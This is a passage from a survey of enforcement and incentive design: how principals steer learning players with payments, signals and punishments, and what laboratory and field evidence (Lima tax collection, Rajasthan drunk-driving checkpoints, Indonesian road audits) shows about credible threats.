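A principal could try to discover a player's payoffs by raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that this fails with learners because earlier payments stay in a learner's record and keep influencing its choices. The principal can therefore infer little about the current offer from when the player switches.

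The method lowers the payment on the action the player has just favoured and raises it on the alternatives. Over time, the average payments approach those that exactly offset the differences between the player's payoffs, so the principal can estimate these differences. Halving the error in the estimate takes about four times as many rounds. With several players, the principal also sends signals that let it keep the others' actions fixed while it studies one player.

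Once it knows the payoffs, this principal maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. If a target is valuable enough, it pays for ever rather than insisting that payments vanish. In the farm example, a principal that values only mutual restraint would pay 2 a season indefinitely if restraint were worth more than that to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no principal can guarantee itself a better long-run average against every kind of no-regret learner, even if it knows the payoffs from the start.

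In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) do the same for games with several stages, where the principal sees only the final outcome of each round and the path that led to it. To find the payment at which a player switches, they test two levels at a time, far enough apart that at least one differs clearly from the true threshold and gives a reliable answer. Each pair of tests cuts the range of possible thresholds by at least 22 per cent, so 16 pairs locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

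Their procedure then computes the best equilibrium for the principal and steers the players to it, with average payments that still shrink to zero, though slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed bound on the distance from the target halves when the game is 16 times as long, and the bound on the average payment halves when it is 256 times as long. The proof also assumes that players start learning afresh whenever the principal attaches a new label to the round. Software might do this if its designers agreed to it, but people probably would not.

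Information can partly replace payment. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025), two players repeatedly decide whether to invest. Only the principal knows whether times are good or bad, and it sends a public signal. Suppose an investor gets 1, or loses 2 if both invest in bad times, and the principal wants both to always invest. The paper proves that in some games of this family, neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments can ensure that they do. In this example, a lasting payment of more than 2 a round for investing would ensure it, because investing is then worthwhile in every case.

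Signals can help players reach the target sooner if the principal commits to its signalling policy before play begins and the players respond by leaning towards the right action. If they start by choosing that action with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the paper's upper bound on the share of rounds off target (at 95 per cent confidence) falls by about 28 per cent. The improvement is a constant factor and does not reduce the payment needed.

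### Payments among the players themselves

Players can also make such commitments to each other, without a principal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let one player, the leader, commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome.

| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
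|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top one time in three and to paying the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of the follower's actions are now worth 2/3, so it is willing to play Left, and the leader averages 1/3. Playing Top always hurts the leader, but it makes Middle less attractive to the follower, much like a randomised punishment. The payment makes Left as good as Right for the follower. Neither the mixing nor the payment alone gives the leader more than 0.

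A leader with one follower can compute its best commitment quickly. With two followers who respond simultaneously, the problem becomes NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time) unless the leader can also send them signals. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether one strategic player can steer learners using only its own actions, without payments.

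Kolumbus and colleagues study people who let learning programs play for them and can instruct the programs to pay each other. In their prisoner's dilemma, without payments, both programs learn to defect and get 1/3 each. If the first user's program offers the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, the second program learns to cooperate. The first user then gets nearly 5/3 and the second slightly more than 1/3. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in a wide range of games at least one user gains by introducing payments. In auctions, such payments support collusion, and in the second-price format, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the seller's revenue can fall almost to zero.

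Mutual promises can also make matters worse. In an example from Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, two drivers head for each other. If only the first swerves, they get 1 and 2, and if only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If neither swerves, each gets −10, and if both do, each gets 0. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first alone swerves. This promise acts as a threat against the first driver itself, which now does better by not swerving, whatever the second does. The second therefore swerves to avoid −10, and their combined payoff is 2 instead of 3. Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that unlimited promises can lead to inefficient outcomes even in games with an efficient equilibrium.

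Geffner and colleagues restore efficiency by capping how much each player can promise in one step and letting any player end the process. Suppose two players get 0 each from mutual A, 10 and −3 from mutual B, and −2 each if they differ. A single round of promises won't get them to B, because the first player would offer only the 1 needed to keep the second at B, leaving the second with −2. In steps of 1, the first player raises its promise six times, until mutual B is worth 4 and 3. If the first player stops early, both return to mutual A, which is still an equilibrium after every step. As with the gradual cuts in transmitting power, each step is too small for the players to exploit, and here the threat of returning to mutual A, which nobody carries out, keeps the first player raising its promise.

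In Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, a player collects a promised payment only if it sticks to an agreed action. If a defector gets 1 from a cooperator and 0.2 from another defector, it will pay up to 0.8 to keep its partner cooperating, and the partner needs only 0.2 to do so. In games made up of pairwise interactions, such payments can support any outcome with the highest combined payoff, in the sense that no player gains by changing only its promises or only its action. But a player might gain by changing both, paying the others to stick to their actions while it switches its own. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues bring back an outside party that combines payments and actions into one binding offer, which each player can only accept or refuse. The result then holds in every finite game.

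### What carries over to punishment

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives the closest proved result for punishment. The principal can lower payoffs as well as raise them, for instance through taxes and subsidies. It leaves the payoffs at the target unchanged and alters the other payoffs so that each player's target action beats every alternative by a fixed margin. The learners, who see only their own results, then play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The principal's average cost also vanishes, because it changes payoffs only when a player deviates from the target.

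The target need not be an equilibrium of the original game. The long-run cost of restraining two learning farms therefore falls from the 2 a season needed with payments to almost nothing. The theorem covers a mixture of taxes and subsidies, not fines alone. If payoffs must stay between 1 and 4, the formula of Ma and colleagues would cut a lone greedy farm's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and raise its restrained neighbour's from 1 to 3.5.

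The same argument works for plain fines, though this is a deduction from their proof that it does not include. If the principal deducts 2 from a greedy farm with probability *p*, restraint is better by 2*p* − 1 on average, whatever the neighbour does. Each greedy season adds that much to the farm's expected regret. The table shows the limits for a farm whose regret never exceeds 100.

| Probability of punishment | Advantage of restraint | Greedy seasons, at most | Punishments, at most |
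|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 2,550 |

These are upper bounds, not forecasts, but they count against Schelling's advice to use the smallest probability that deters. A farm that calculates holds back as firmly when the probability of punishment is 0.51 as when it is 1, but at 0.51 a farm that learns can take 50 times as long to find out that greed leaves it worse off, and the principal may have to punish it far more often before then.

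Whether a learner must be punished before it responds depends on what it can see. Multiplicative weights uses the payoff that every action would have earned, so a farm that knew the deduction was certain could account for it without ever being punished. A farm that sees only its own results cannot do this. Learning procedures designed for that situation, including the one Ma and colleagues use as their example, keep a small probability on every action, so they still try greed occasionally. If nobody punishes these trials, the farm learns that greed is profitable, whatever the principal has announced. This follows from how the procedures work, but none of these papers proves a theorem about threats that a principal announces and never carries out.

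A limited stock of punishments is therefore much less effective against learners. Under ranked enforcement, one available collection could make 10,000 calculating players settle without being used. Learners that keep experimenting would eventually exhaust any fixed stock, and the farms would then learn to be greedy. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove the corresponding result only for payments.

The timing of punishment also matters. Suppose a farm using multiplicative weights has had 1,000 seasons of unpunished greed, so that greed leads restraint by 1,000 in its record. A certain deduction of 2 reduces the lead by 1 a season, so the farm needs another 1,000 seasons before it is as likely to hold back as to be greedy. If the deduction comes only with probability *p* = 0.6, it needs about 5,000. Punishing early helps the principal, since a farm with 1,000 punished seasons behind it would go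 on mostly holding back for some time after enforcement stopped. This agrees with Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues' case for intensive policing while offenders are still learning, but the calculation rests on one learning rule with a perfect memory.

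## What laboratory experiments show

Laboratory experiments show whether people respond to the announcement of a punishment, as a calculating player does, or only after being punished, as some learning programs do. In many of these experiments, software or the experimenter carries out the rule, so participants have no reason to doubt the threat, and researchers learn only whether people understand the rule and act on it. To test whether a threat is credible, researchers have to let another participant choose whether to inspect or punish at their own expense.

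### Ranked enforcement with a reliable collector

In 2021 Chassang and colleagues tested ranked enforcement on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants played in groups of ten. Each started with 100 points, owed all of them, and could settle for an amount that rose from 89 to 91 points over 45 seconds. The experimenter could collect from only one of those who refused, and always did. Participants played five games and were paid for their average score in the last four, with 100 points worth $8.

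The table compares three versions of the game, played by 210 people.

| Version | Share who settled | Points collected per person |
|---|---|---|
| Random enforcement | 44.3% | 39.9 |
| Announced order | 51.1% | 46.0 |
| Announced order, with live updates of each player's place in line | 76.1% | 68.6 |

Under random enforcement, the groups ended up between the equilibrium where everybody settles and the one where nobody does. People who settled did worse than those who refused. If each of the other nine settled 44 per cent of the time, a person who refused faced about an 18 per cent chance of collection, so refusing lost 18 points on average, while settling lost about 90. Some people may have settled because they expected the others to, and others because they disliked the risk or felt that people should pay their debts.

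Announcing an order of enforcement raised the share of players who settled by only 6.8 percentage points (p = 0.27). The order did seem to help the groups that settled least. In a larger set of sessions, the 20th percentile of group settlement rates rose from 30 to 40 per cent, although this result is of borderline statistical significance. Unlike random enforcement, an order gives at least one player a reason to settle whatever the others do.

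Live updates raised the rate under random enforcement by 31.8 points, far more than chance could explain. Participants settled sooner with updates than without them, even though they could have used the updates to wait and see whether others refused.

Even so, almost a quarter of the participants did not settle. A person at the front of the line who refused lost 100 points instead of 90, a difference worth about 20 cents in each paid game. Chassang and colleagues observe that people sometimes choose a plainly worse option when it costs them little. In another version, they started the price at 80 instead of 89, which made settling early about five times as rewarding. Those who settled then did so an average of 3.3 seconds after they became able to, instead of 5.2. But the share who settled (73.5 per cent against 70.8) and the revenue hardly changed, because 45 seconds was enough time even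 for slow players. The extra speed might have mattered more with a tighter deadline.

The results also suggest how far people reason about each other. About half of those who settled under an announced order did so while at least two people were still ahead of them, so many seem to have trusted the people in front to settle. But 44 per cent also settled under random enforcement, where that trust was a mistake, so some of these people may have been cautious or confused. Participants who received updates tended to let their place in line improve slightly more before settling, perhaps because they relied on the updates in place of some of this reasoning.

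If people can trust the player just ahead of them but need time to react, a principal might do better to split a large group. Chassang and colleagues give the example of 100 players, ten collections, a deadline of 50 seconds and a reaction time of ten seconds. In a single line, eleven people settle every ten seconds (the ten at the front and the one behind them), so 55 settle by the deadline. In ten lines of ten with one collection each, two people settle in every line every ten seconds, so all 100 settle by the deadline. Chassang and colleagues have not tested this.

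The experiment shows that people respond much better to a ranking when they can see it working, at least for small sums and within 45 seconds. A separate run in which one player in five could not settle gave similar results. The experiment cannot show whether taxpayers would believe a tax office, because the experimenter always collected. Chassang and colleagues note that a real authority may prefer not to seize middle-income people's property, and may have to carry out its early threats to show that it is serious.

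### How many steps people take

Earlier experiments tested a similar chain of reasoning, based on the schemes of Abreu and Matsushima. In these schemes, the principal divides a game into many small pieces and fines only the first player to depart from the target. Theorists had disagreed about whether this would work on real people, and *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996) reports a test with 90 students.

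Two players each choose red or blue. If both choose red, each gets 480 points, if both choose blue, each gets 240, and if they differ, neither gets anything. The principal wants both to choose blue, although both players would rather both choose red. The principal divides the game into 12 pieces, each worth a twelfth of the full payoffs, and each player writes down a choice for every piece. Whoever chooses red in the earliest piece pays a fine of 90, and both pay if they first choose red in the same piece.

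If both players plan to choose red from the first piece onwards, a player who switches to blue for that piece alone loses 40 points but avoids the 90-point fine, so nobody should start with red. If both know this, the second piece becomes the first at which anyone could choose red, and the same argument rules out red there. Repeating the argument for all twelve pieces leaves only blue. With eight pieces, a piece is worth at most 60 points and the argument still works. With four, a piece is worth up to 120 points, more than the fine, so the argument fails at the first step.

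The students did the opposite of what the theory predicts. They played 14 rounds for money, each with a new partner. In the last seven rounds of the sessions with 8 and 12 pieces, only one sequence in 30 was entirely blue. In the last round of the session with 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 students chose only blue. Whatever the number of pieces, the typical student chose blue about three or four times and then red for the rest. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people follow the argument for only about four steps.

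Players also scored higher by stopping early. Two players who both switched to red after four of 12 pieces got 310 points each after the fine, while two who followed the theory to the end got 240. In a second experiment, with another 90 students, the target was the better outcome for both players but the riskier one to aim for. This time, going from eight pieces to 12 helped. With 12 pieces, 38 per cent of sequences were entirely on target, while with eight, such sequences had disappeared by the last round. But four pieces did slightly better than 12, at 43 per cent, although the theory gives no guarantee for four.

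Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, repeated the test with 174 students, ten pieces, a fine of 50, and payoffs of 200 for the outcome both players prefer and 100 for the target. They also tried a version in which partners take turns and see each other's choices, and whoever last chose off target pays the fine. Theorists had suggested that taking turns would make the reasoning easier.

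| | Partners choose at the same time | Partners take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Games on target, first paid round | 0% | 7% |
| Games on target, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Games on target, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Choices that avoid the plainly worse option | 95% | 98% |

Almost all the students avoided options that were worse whatever their partner did, so they understood the fine. But they did not carry the reasoning through to the end. They improved with practice, staying on target for an average of three or four of the ten pieces at first and for most of them by the last round. Chassang and colleagues argue that a public authority cannot count on such improvement, because a policy that fails at first is unlikely to survive.

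Taking turns did not help these students, while live updates helped Chassang and colleagues' participants a great deal, probably because the updates left them less to predict. When the fine depends on who was the last to choose off target, the first player must reason backwards through the 19 choices still to come. A taxpayer who has just reached the front of the line has nothing left to predict, because the choices that matter have already been made.

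### Punishing only the lowest contributor

In a public-goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a common pot that benefits the whole group. Suppose four players have 10 units each, and every unit in the pot pays 0.5 to each of them. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 20. But a player who keeps a unit gets 1 from it instead of 0.5, so in the only equilibrium nobody contributes and each gets 10.

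Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, study an enforcer that punishes only the least compliant member of the group. An illustrative rule shows why this can be enough. Each unit contributed costs the giver a net 0.5, and the enforcer deducts from the lowest contributor slightly more than it would have cost that player to get out of last place. If the contributions are 10, 9, 8 and 5, the lowest contributor could have passed the next lowest by giving 9 instead of 5, at a net cost of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the deduction is a little over 2. If several players tie for last, each loses a little over 0.5, the net cost of giving one more unit. Anyone who contributes all 10 is not punished.

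If anyone gives less than 10, a player in last place would therefore have done better by giving more. The only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute everything, in which case the enforcer deducts nothing. Like a principal who announces an order, this enforcer concentrates a small capacity to punish where it has the most effect, but here the players' own behaviour determines the order, and the enforcer has to observe every contribution exactly.

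In the experiment reported in the working paper *Gun For Hire*, groups could pay for an enforcer. The enforcer was a fixed mechanism, so it always carried out its punishments. Participants chose to pay for it more than 70 per cent of the time, and it raised their welfare by 15 to 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from members punishing each other less. Such punishments destroy the money of both sides, so the welfare gain does not measure how much the enforcer raised contributions.

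Unlike a principal outside the game, players who punish each other also risk retaliation. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, found that punishment among peers had modest effects when its targets could punish back. This held for individuals and for teams of three who discussed their decisions.

### Penalties too weak to deter

In theory, a penalty below the threshold has no effect on a player who maximises its payoff. With real people, such a penalty may make behaviour worse. In an early draft by Strassmair (2007) and a co-author, participants could take money from others under different combinations of detection probability and penalty, with instructions that avoided words such as "theft". On average, participants took more as the expected penalty rose, except when it became very high.

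Other studies had found that small penalties can weaken people's motives to behave decently. Someone who would have left the money alone out of fairness may treat a small expected penalty as the price of taking it. If so, a principal that aims for an expected penalty just above the threshold but misjudges the payoffs may see more violations than if it had announced nothing. The averages combine people who care about fairness with people who do not, so a principal whose players are nearly all of one type could see a different result.

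### When people decide whether to inspect

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports an experiment with 196 people that tested the inspection game's prediction that heavier fines reduce inspections but not violations. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the same design. Two participants who had earned money in a quiz could each steal from the other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check on a participant and got 10 for catching a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half. Groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

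Software fined every thief an inspector caught, but the inspector was a person who chose whether to look and had to pay to do so. In equilibrium, inspectors look 83 per cent of the time under the low fine and 20 per cent under the high one, which leaves a thief indifferent between stealing and not stealing. The equilibrium theft rate is 50 per cent under both fines.

Both theft and inspection fell when the fine rose, and theft fell more. Under the high fine, people inspected more than 20 per cent of the time, so stealing lost money on average, and fewer than half of the participants stole. Under the low fine, they inspected less than 83 per cent of the time, and the theft rate was above one half. The fine affected theft because inspectors adjusted in the predicted direction but by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people's rationality is limited.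 They simulated players who perceive their surroundings imperfectly or make random errors, and found signs of both weaknesses in the participants.

Half of the sessions began with the high fine and half with the low one, and the order made no difference to this conclusion. But each fine applied for only 15 rounds, and Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game. With more rounds to learn, inspectors might cut their inspections further, and theft might then gradually rise again.

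The predicted theft rate also depends on who gets the fine. If the inspectors had kept the fines instead of getting a fixed reward of 10, theft in equilibrium would have been 83 per cent under the low fine and 20 per cent under the high one. In that case, a heavier fine deters even perfectly rational thieves, because it makes inspecting more profitable. A bonus that inspectors pay to honest people increases theft, because it makes inspecting less profitable. With the fixed reward of 10 and a bonus of 5 for each honest person inspected, inspecting would pay only if more than two thirds of participants stole. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) sets out these predictions for fines and bonuses that pass between the two sides, and reports an experiment in which fines deterred violations.

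### When people decide whether to punish

Punishment is a harder test of credibility when it comes after the damage is done and at the punisher's own expense than when inspectors earn a reward for each thief they catch. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) ran this harder test with students in Nottingham in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*. They paired an employer, who acts as the principal, with a worker for at least 70 rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

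| Payoffs (principal, player) | Player works | Player shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal inspects | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
| Principal does not inspect | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

In the equilibrium of a single round, the principal inspects with probability 3/4 and the player shirks with probability 3/4. In some versions, the principal could then spend up to 5 points to raise or lower the player's payoff by three times that amount. Some principals could do this only after inspecting, and others could do it whether or not they had inspected. The principal could always tell from its own payoff whether the player had worked.

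A selfish principal would never spend points on punishment in a single round, but in a long relationship it may gain by punishing now if that makes the player work later. The table shows averages over the first 70 rounds.

| What the principal could add | Inspections | Shirking | Principal's earnings | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Deductions, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
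| Deductions at any time | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Rewards, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Both, only after inspecting | 66% | 31% | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Both at any time | 20% | 11% | 35.5 | 29.2 |

Even without deductions, players shirked much less than in the single-round equilibrium, presumably because the pairs stayed together. The threat of deductions cut shirking by more than a third, though principals did not always carry it out. Principals who could punish at any time punished 71 per cent of the shirking they caught by inspecting, but only 37 per cent of the shirking when they had not inspected. When they punished, they usually deducted the maximum. Principals who could punish only after inspecting punished 62 per cent of the time.

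When the principal could punish at any time, these rates were high enough to make shirking less profitable than working. On average, a shirker lost about 9 points to deductions after an inspection and about 5 without one. With inspections in 55 per cent of rounds, shirking earned about 17 points a round and working earned 20. Without deductions, shirking would have earned 24 at the same inspection rate. When the principal could punish only after inspecting, shirking and working both earned about 20 by the same calculation, yet shirking was just as rare.

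Punishing players did not visibly improve their behaviour. Shirkers who received the maximum deduction after an inspection shirked again in about half of the next rounds, as did those whom the principal let off. Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that deductions worked mainly as a threat. Punishment may also have looked useless because the players who kept shirking were those whom the threat did not deter, even if it deterred others. In the few rounds when a principal punished a player who had worked, that player was more likely to shirk in the next round.

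The experiment shows that people will carry out a threat at their own expense often enough for others to respect it. It does not show why, because a principal who punishes may be protecting its future earnings or may be angry. The principal also lost little by punishing, at most 5 points a round, and dealt with a single player whom it would meet again, whereas an agency that faces thousands of strangers has less to gain from each punishment.

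The principals in Nottingham also knew for certain who had shirked. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) considers punishers who are unsure. Someone who is 80 per cent certain that a farm was greedy may accept a one-in-five risk of wrongly deducting 2 from it, but not of wrongly deducting 50. A larger fine may therefore make punishers more reluctant, which weakens its deterrent effect on offenders who expect this reluctance. In the accompanying experiment, participants state in advance what they would do in each situation, so the researchers can separate a larger fine's direct effect on offenders from its indirect effect through punishers' willingness to impose it.

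Rewards did at least as well as deductions in Nottingham, and much better when the principal could give them without inspecting. In that case, players who had worked without an inspection shirked in 2 per cent of the next rounds if they had received the full reward, and in 32 per cent if the reward did not come. Rewards increased both sides' earnings, while deductions increased only the principal's. Principals who had both instruments and could use them at any time gave rewards in 71 per cent of rounds and made deductions in 5 per cent.

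The design favours rewards, since each point the principal gives up becomes three for the player. A wage bonus transfers money only one for one, which would make rewards less attractive to the principal. Nosenzo and colleagues ran versions in which each point spent on deductions or rewards changed the player's earnings by just one point. Neither shirking nor inspections differed significantly from the game without deductions or rewards.

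## Field trials and enforcement systems in operation

Researchers have tested intervention rules outside the laboratory on taxpayers, drivers, village officials, mayors, probationers and street gangs, but not in wireless networks, where the study of these rules began. Park and van der Schaar, Xiao and colleagues, and Canzian and colleagues support their rules with proofs, worked examples and simulations, and none reports a device that has policed real users. The field evidence comes from public authorities, whose threats depend on staff, budgets and often the cooperation of courts or banks.

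### Dated threats to taxpayers in Lima

In 2021 Chassang and colleagues tried ranked enforcement in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. The district collected property tax and charges for services such as refuse collection every quarter. If people did not pay, it could have their banks seize the money, but only after sending a formal legal warning, or writ. Seizures were the scarce resource, because the office could send almost 6,000 writs a month at less than 5 soles each (a little over a dollar), but only about 400 seizure orders, at about 67 soles each.

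By 5 April, 13,432 people who owed more than 100 soles had missed the first-quarter deadline. The researchers split them at random into two groups of almost equal size. The office followed its ordinary procedure for one group. It notified people in bulk, sent writs to more than half of them, waited, and then seized money mainly from those who owed the most. Officials used their own judgement about whom to pursue.

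Each week, the office ranked people in the other group by the money it could expect per seizure. The 400 highest-ranked people who had paid no more than half of their bill received a letter saying the office would start collecting by force by a set date, six weeks away on average. The next 400 received a date 12 weeks away. Everyone else learned what they owed and that the office could move them up the list at any time. The office refilled the top group each week as people paid or had money seized. In June it widened the top group to 600 because it was making far fewer seizures than it could.

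| | Ordinary procedure | Dated threats |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6,728 | 6,704 |
| People notified of their debt | 4,314 | 1,573 |
| People sent a writ | 3,620 | 1,306 |
| People whose money the office seized | 531 | 533 |
| Share of ignored writs that led to a seizure | 31% | 97% |

Over five months the office collected 9.2 per cent more from the group with dated threats. A few very large payments can distort this total, so Chassang and colleagues also estimated the effect from how often people paid, and got 7.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 10.5). The office achieved this with the same number of seizures and about a third as many other collection actions.

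No law required the office to keep to its dates, but it had some credibility because it had refused tax amnesties for two years. Of the 371 people who missed their date for first-quarter debts, it seized money from 353, or 95 per cent, though 19 days late on average. The letters increased payment even before the office had acted against anybody. In the opening weeks, more of the first recipients paid than of comparable people under the ordinary procedure.

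The effect may also have lasted beyond the quarter. Among people ranked high enough to receive an early letter, second-quarter debts averaged 1.23 times first-quarter debts under the ordinary procedure and 1.01 times in the group with dated threats. Chassang and colleagues read this as a sign that the office was building a reputation.

There is little sign that Lima's taxpayers settled because they expected those ahead of them to settle, as people do in the theory of ranked enforcement. People who received the 12-week date could have worked out that they would soon be at the front of the line, yet they paid at about the same rate as people under the ordinary procedure. Those told only that the office might move them up paid slightly less often, probably because the letter revealed that they were a low priority. Taxpayers' choices did affect one another through the office's weekly list, where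 each payment let the office threaten somebody else.

The trial took place in Jesús María, a district that eventually collects most of what people owe. At the end of 2020, about 12 per cent of property tax and 24 per cent of service charges were overdue. The trial shows that a working tax office can use its seizures better, but it doesn't show whether the method could restore payment where hardly anyone pays.

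### Weak threats that worked anyway

In Lima, the tax office lost a good deal by sending fewer and firmer threats, because people responded even to threats that were seldom carried out. Under the ordinary procedure, most ignored writs had no consequences, and taxpayers had lived with this system for years. Even so, a writ raised a person's chance of making a payment in a given week by about 3.3 percentage points, almost as much as a dated letter (3.6 points). Receiving both raised it by about 5.7 points.

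Chassang and colleagues suggest that taxpayers may persistently fail to learn how rarely the office follows up. They do not conclude that taxpayers ignore information, since the letters that revealed a low priority seem to have reduced payments. But because the writs had such a strong effect, they were unwilling to model taxpayers as knowing the odds of follow-up and responding rationally.

It also created a trade-off that the theory had left out. Dated threats were effective, but the office could issue only as many as it could carry out, and it reached 1,838 people with them in five months. The ordinary procedure used weaker threats but reached twice as many people. To find the best mixture, the researchers fitted a model of how people responded to each letter and action, and used it to simulate other policies.

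| Simulated policy | People sent a dated threat | Writs | Seizures | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As carried out, with seizures about nine weeks after the letter | 1,862 | 1,101 | 557 | 7.5% |
| Six-week dates strictly kept, with fewer people threatened at a time | 1,101 | 699 | 536 | 1.8% |
| Eight-week dates, 400 people at a time | 1,500 | 911 | 552 | 5.9% |
| The same, with as many writs as the ordinary procedure | 1,523 | 3,450 | 547 | 10.8% |
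| The same, with people ranked only by how much they owe | 1,451 | 3,450 | 595 | 12.3% |
| Two rounds of 500 people with seven-week dates | 1,000 | 3,450 | 641 | 11.3% |

The office's lateness seems to have helped, as the hypothetical ten-day deadline would suggest. If the office had kept strictly to six weeks, the gain would have been too small to distinguish from zero. The best versions keep the wide use of writs and add dated threats. The district adopted the policy in the last row, which is easy to run but uses about 110 more seizures than either trial group, so better use of the same capacity would not explain all of its gain.

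The simulations assume that people would keep responding to each kind of letter as they did in 2021. Writs that bring in money because people overestimate the threat could lose their effect if the office sent thousands every quarter and people learned the actual risk. Chassang and colleagues suggest slowing this learning by telling low-priority taxpayers less about their place in the priority order and by seizing money from a few of them.

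The trial has two limitations. The dated threats took less work, so employees assigned to them often helped with the ordinary group, which probably made the measured difference too small. The trial also covered only one district, which was unusually cooperative.

### Drivers who had to find out for themselves

The Lima office wrote to everyone it threatened, whereas police in the Indian state of Rajasthan began checking for drunk drivers without announcing it, and drivers learned of the campaign from the checks on the road. Such checks had been very rare before then. Surveyors visited the areas of police stations outside the campaign on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven.

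Banerjee and colleagues tested drunk-driving checkpoints with the Rajasthan police in 2010 and 2011, at 223 police stations. Seventy-six stations continued as usual, as a control group. The others set up checkpoints on one, two or three evenings a week for between one and three months. Some stations always used the road that the local police chief thought best for catching drunk drivers. The rest moved their checkpoints at random among the chief's three best roads, on a schedule the researchers drew in advance. Drivers who were caught usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees, then about $50, and lost the use of their vehicle for a time.

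The police had promised only the researchers that they would follow the schedule, and they followed it imperfectly. Surveyors found a checkpoint in place on about 63 per cent of the occasions they monitored. Stations assigned three checkpoints a week missed more than the others.

Over the campaign and the following three months, night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent across all the stations with checkpoints. Most of the gain came from stations that rotated, where accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent, the latter on weaker statistical evidence. Checkpoints that stayed on the best road had no significant effect on either. (The abstract of Banerjee and colleagues credits the figures of 17 and 25 per cent to the rotating checkpoints, but the tables show that they are averages over both kinds.)

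Drivers seem to have avoided fixed checkpoints by changing roads. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked and as the weeks went by. Where the checkpoint rotated, the number hardly fell. After the campaign, the researchers asked all the stations to hold one more check on the second-best road, and about 60 per cent did. Police who had been rotating caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers there than police at stations without a campaign.

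Banerjee and colleagues' argument for intensive policing of one place assumed that offenders take time to learn. Drivers in the trial learned about the checkpoints on the main road almost at once and had other roads to use. They also expected little enforcement from the police, whose earlier traffic campaigns had consisted of one or two checkpoints. The researchers fitted a model of drivers' beliefs to the results and used it to find the best way to spread 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days.

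| What drivers believe at the start | Do police announce the campaign? | Best length | Share of checks on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the trial suggests they believed | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| What the trial suggests they believed | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| The true length and intensity of campaigns | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| The true length and intensity of campaigns | Yes | More than 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | About 100% |

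Drivers who expect the police to give up soon have to see them on every road for a long time, while drivers who already know how the police work only need to learn that a campaign has started. The quickest way to tell them is to concentrate checkpoints on the road with the most drunk driving. This helps reconcile the trial with the case for crackdowns, which assumed that people knew the risk they faced. The percentages are less certain than the pattern because the model estimates very imprecisely how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint.

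The checkpoints also deterred sober drivers, a drawback that the accident figures do not measure. Traffic on the checked roads fell by much more than the 2 or 3 per cent of drivers who were drunk. The sober drivers may have been avoiding delays, or they may have lacked a licence.

The trial provides a lot of evidence about how individuals learn of a risk and avoid it, but not about how they respond to each other, because a driver's chance of meeting the police depended on the police schedule and hardly at all on how many other people had been drinking.

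### A promise to audit every village

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of a guaranteed inspection. In 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, elected teams were about to build gravel roads with government grants of roughly $8,800 each. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects, but it promised to check every project in 283 randomly chosen villages.

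The villages in this group heard about the audit at a public meeting, after they had received the grant but before they bought any materials. A letter from the agency followed about two months later. To show that the threat was real, auditors then visited one village in each subdistrict during construction. After the roads were finished, they audited all the villages, as promised.

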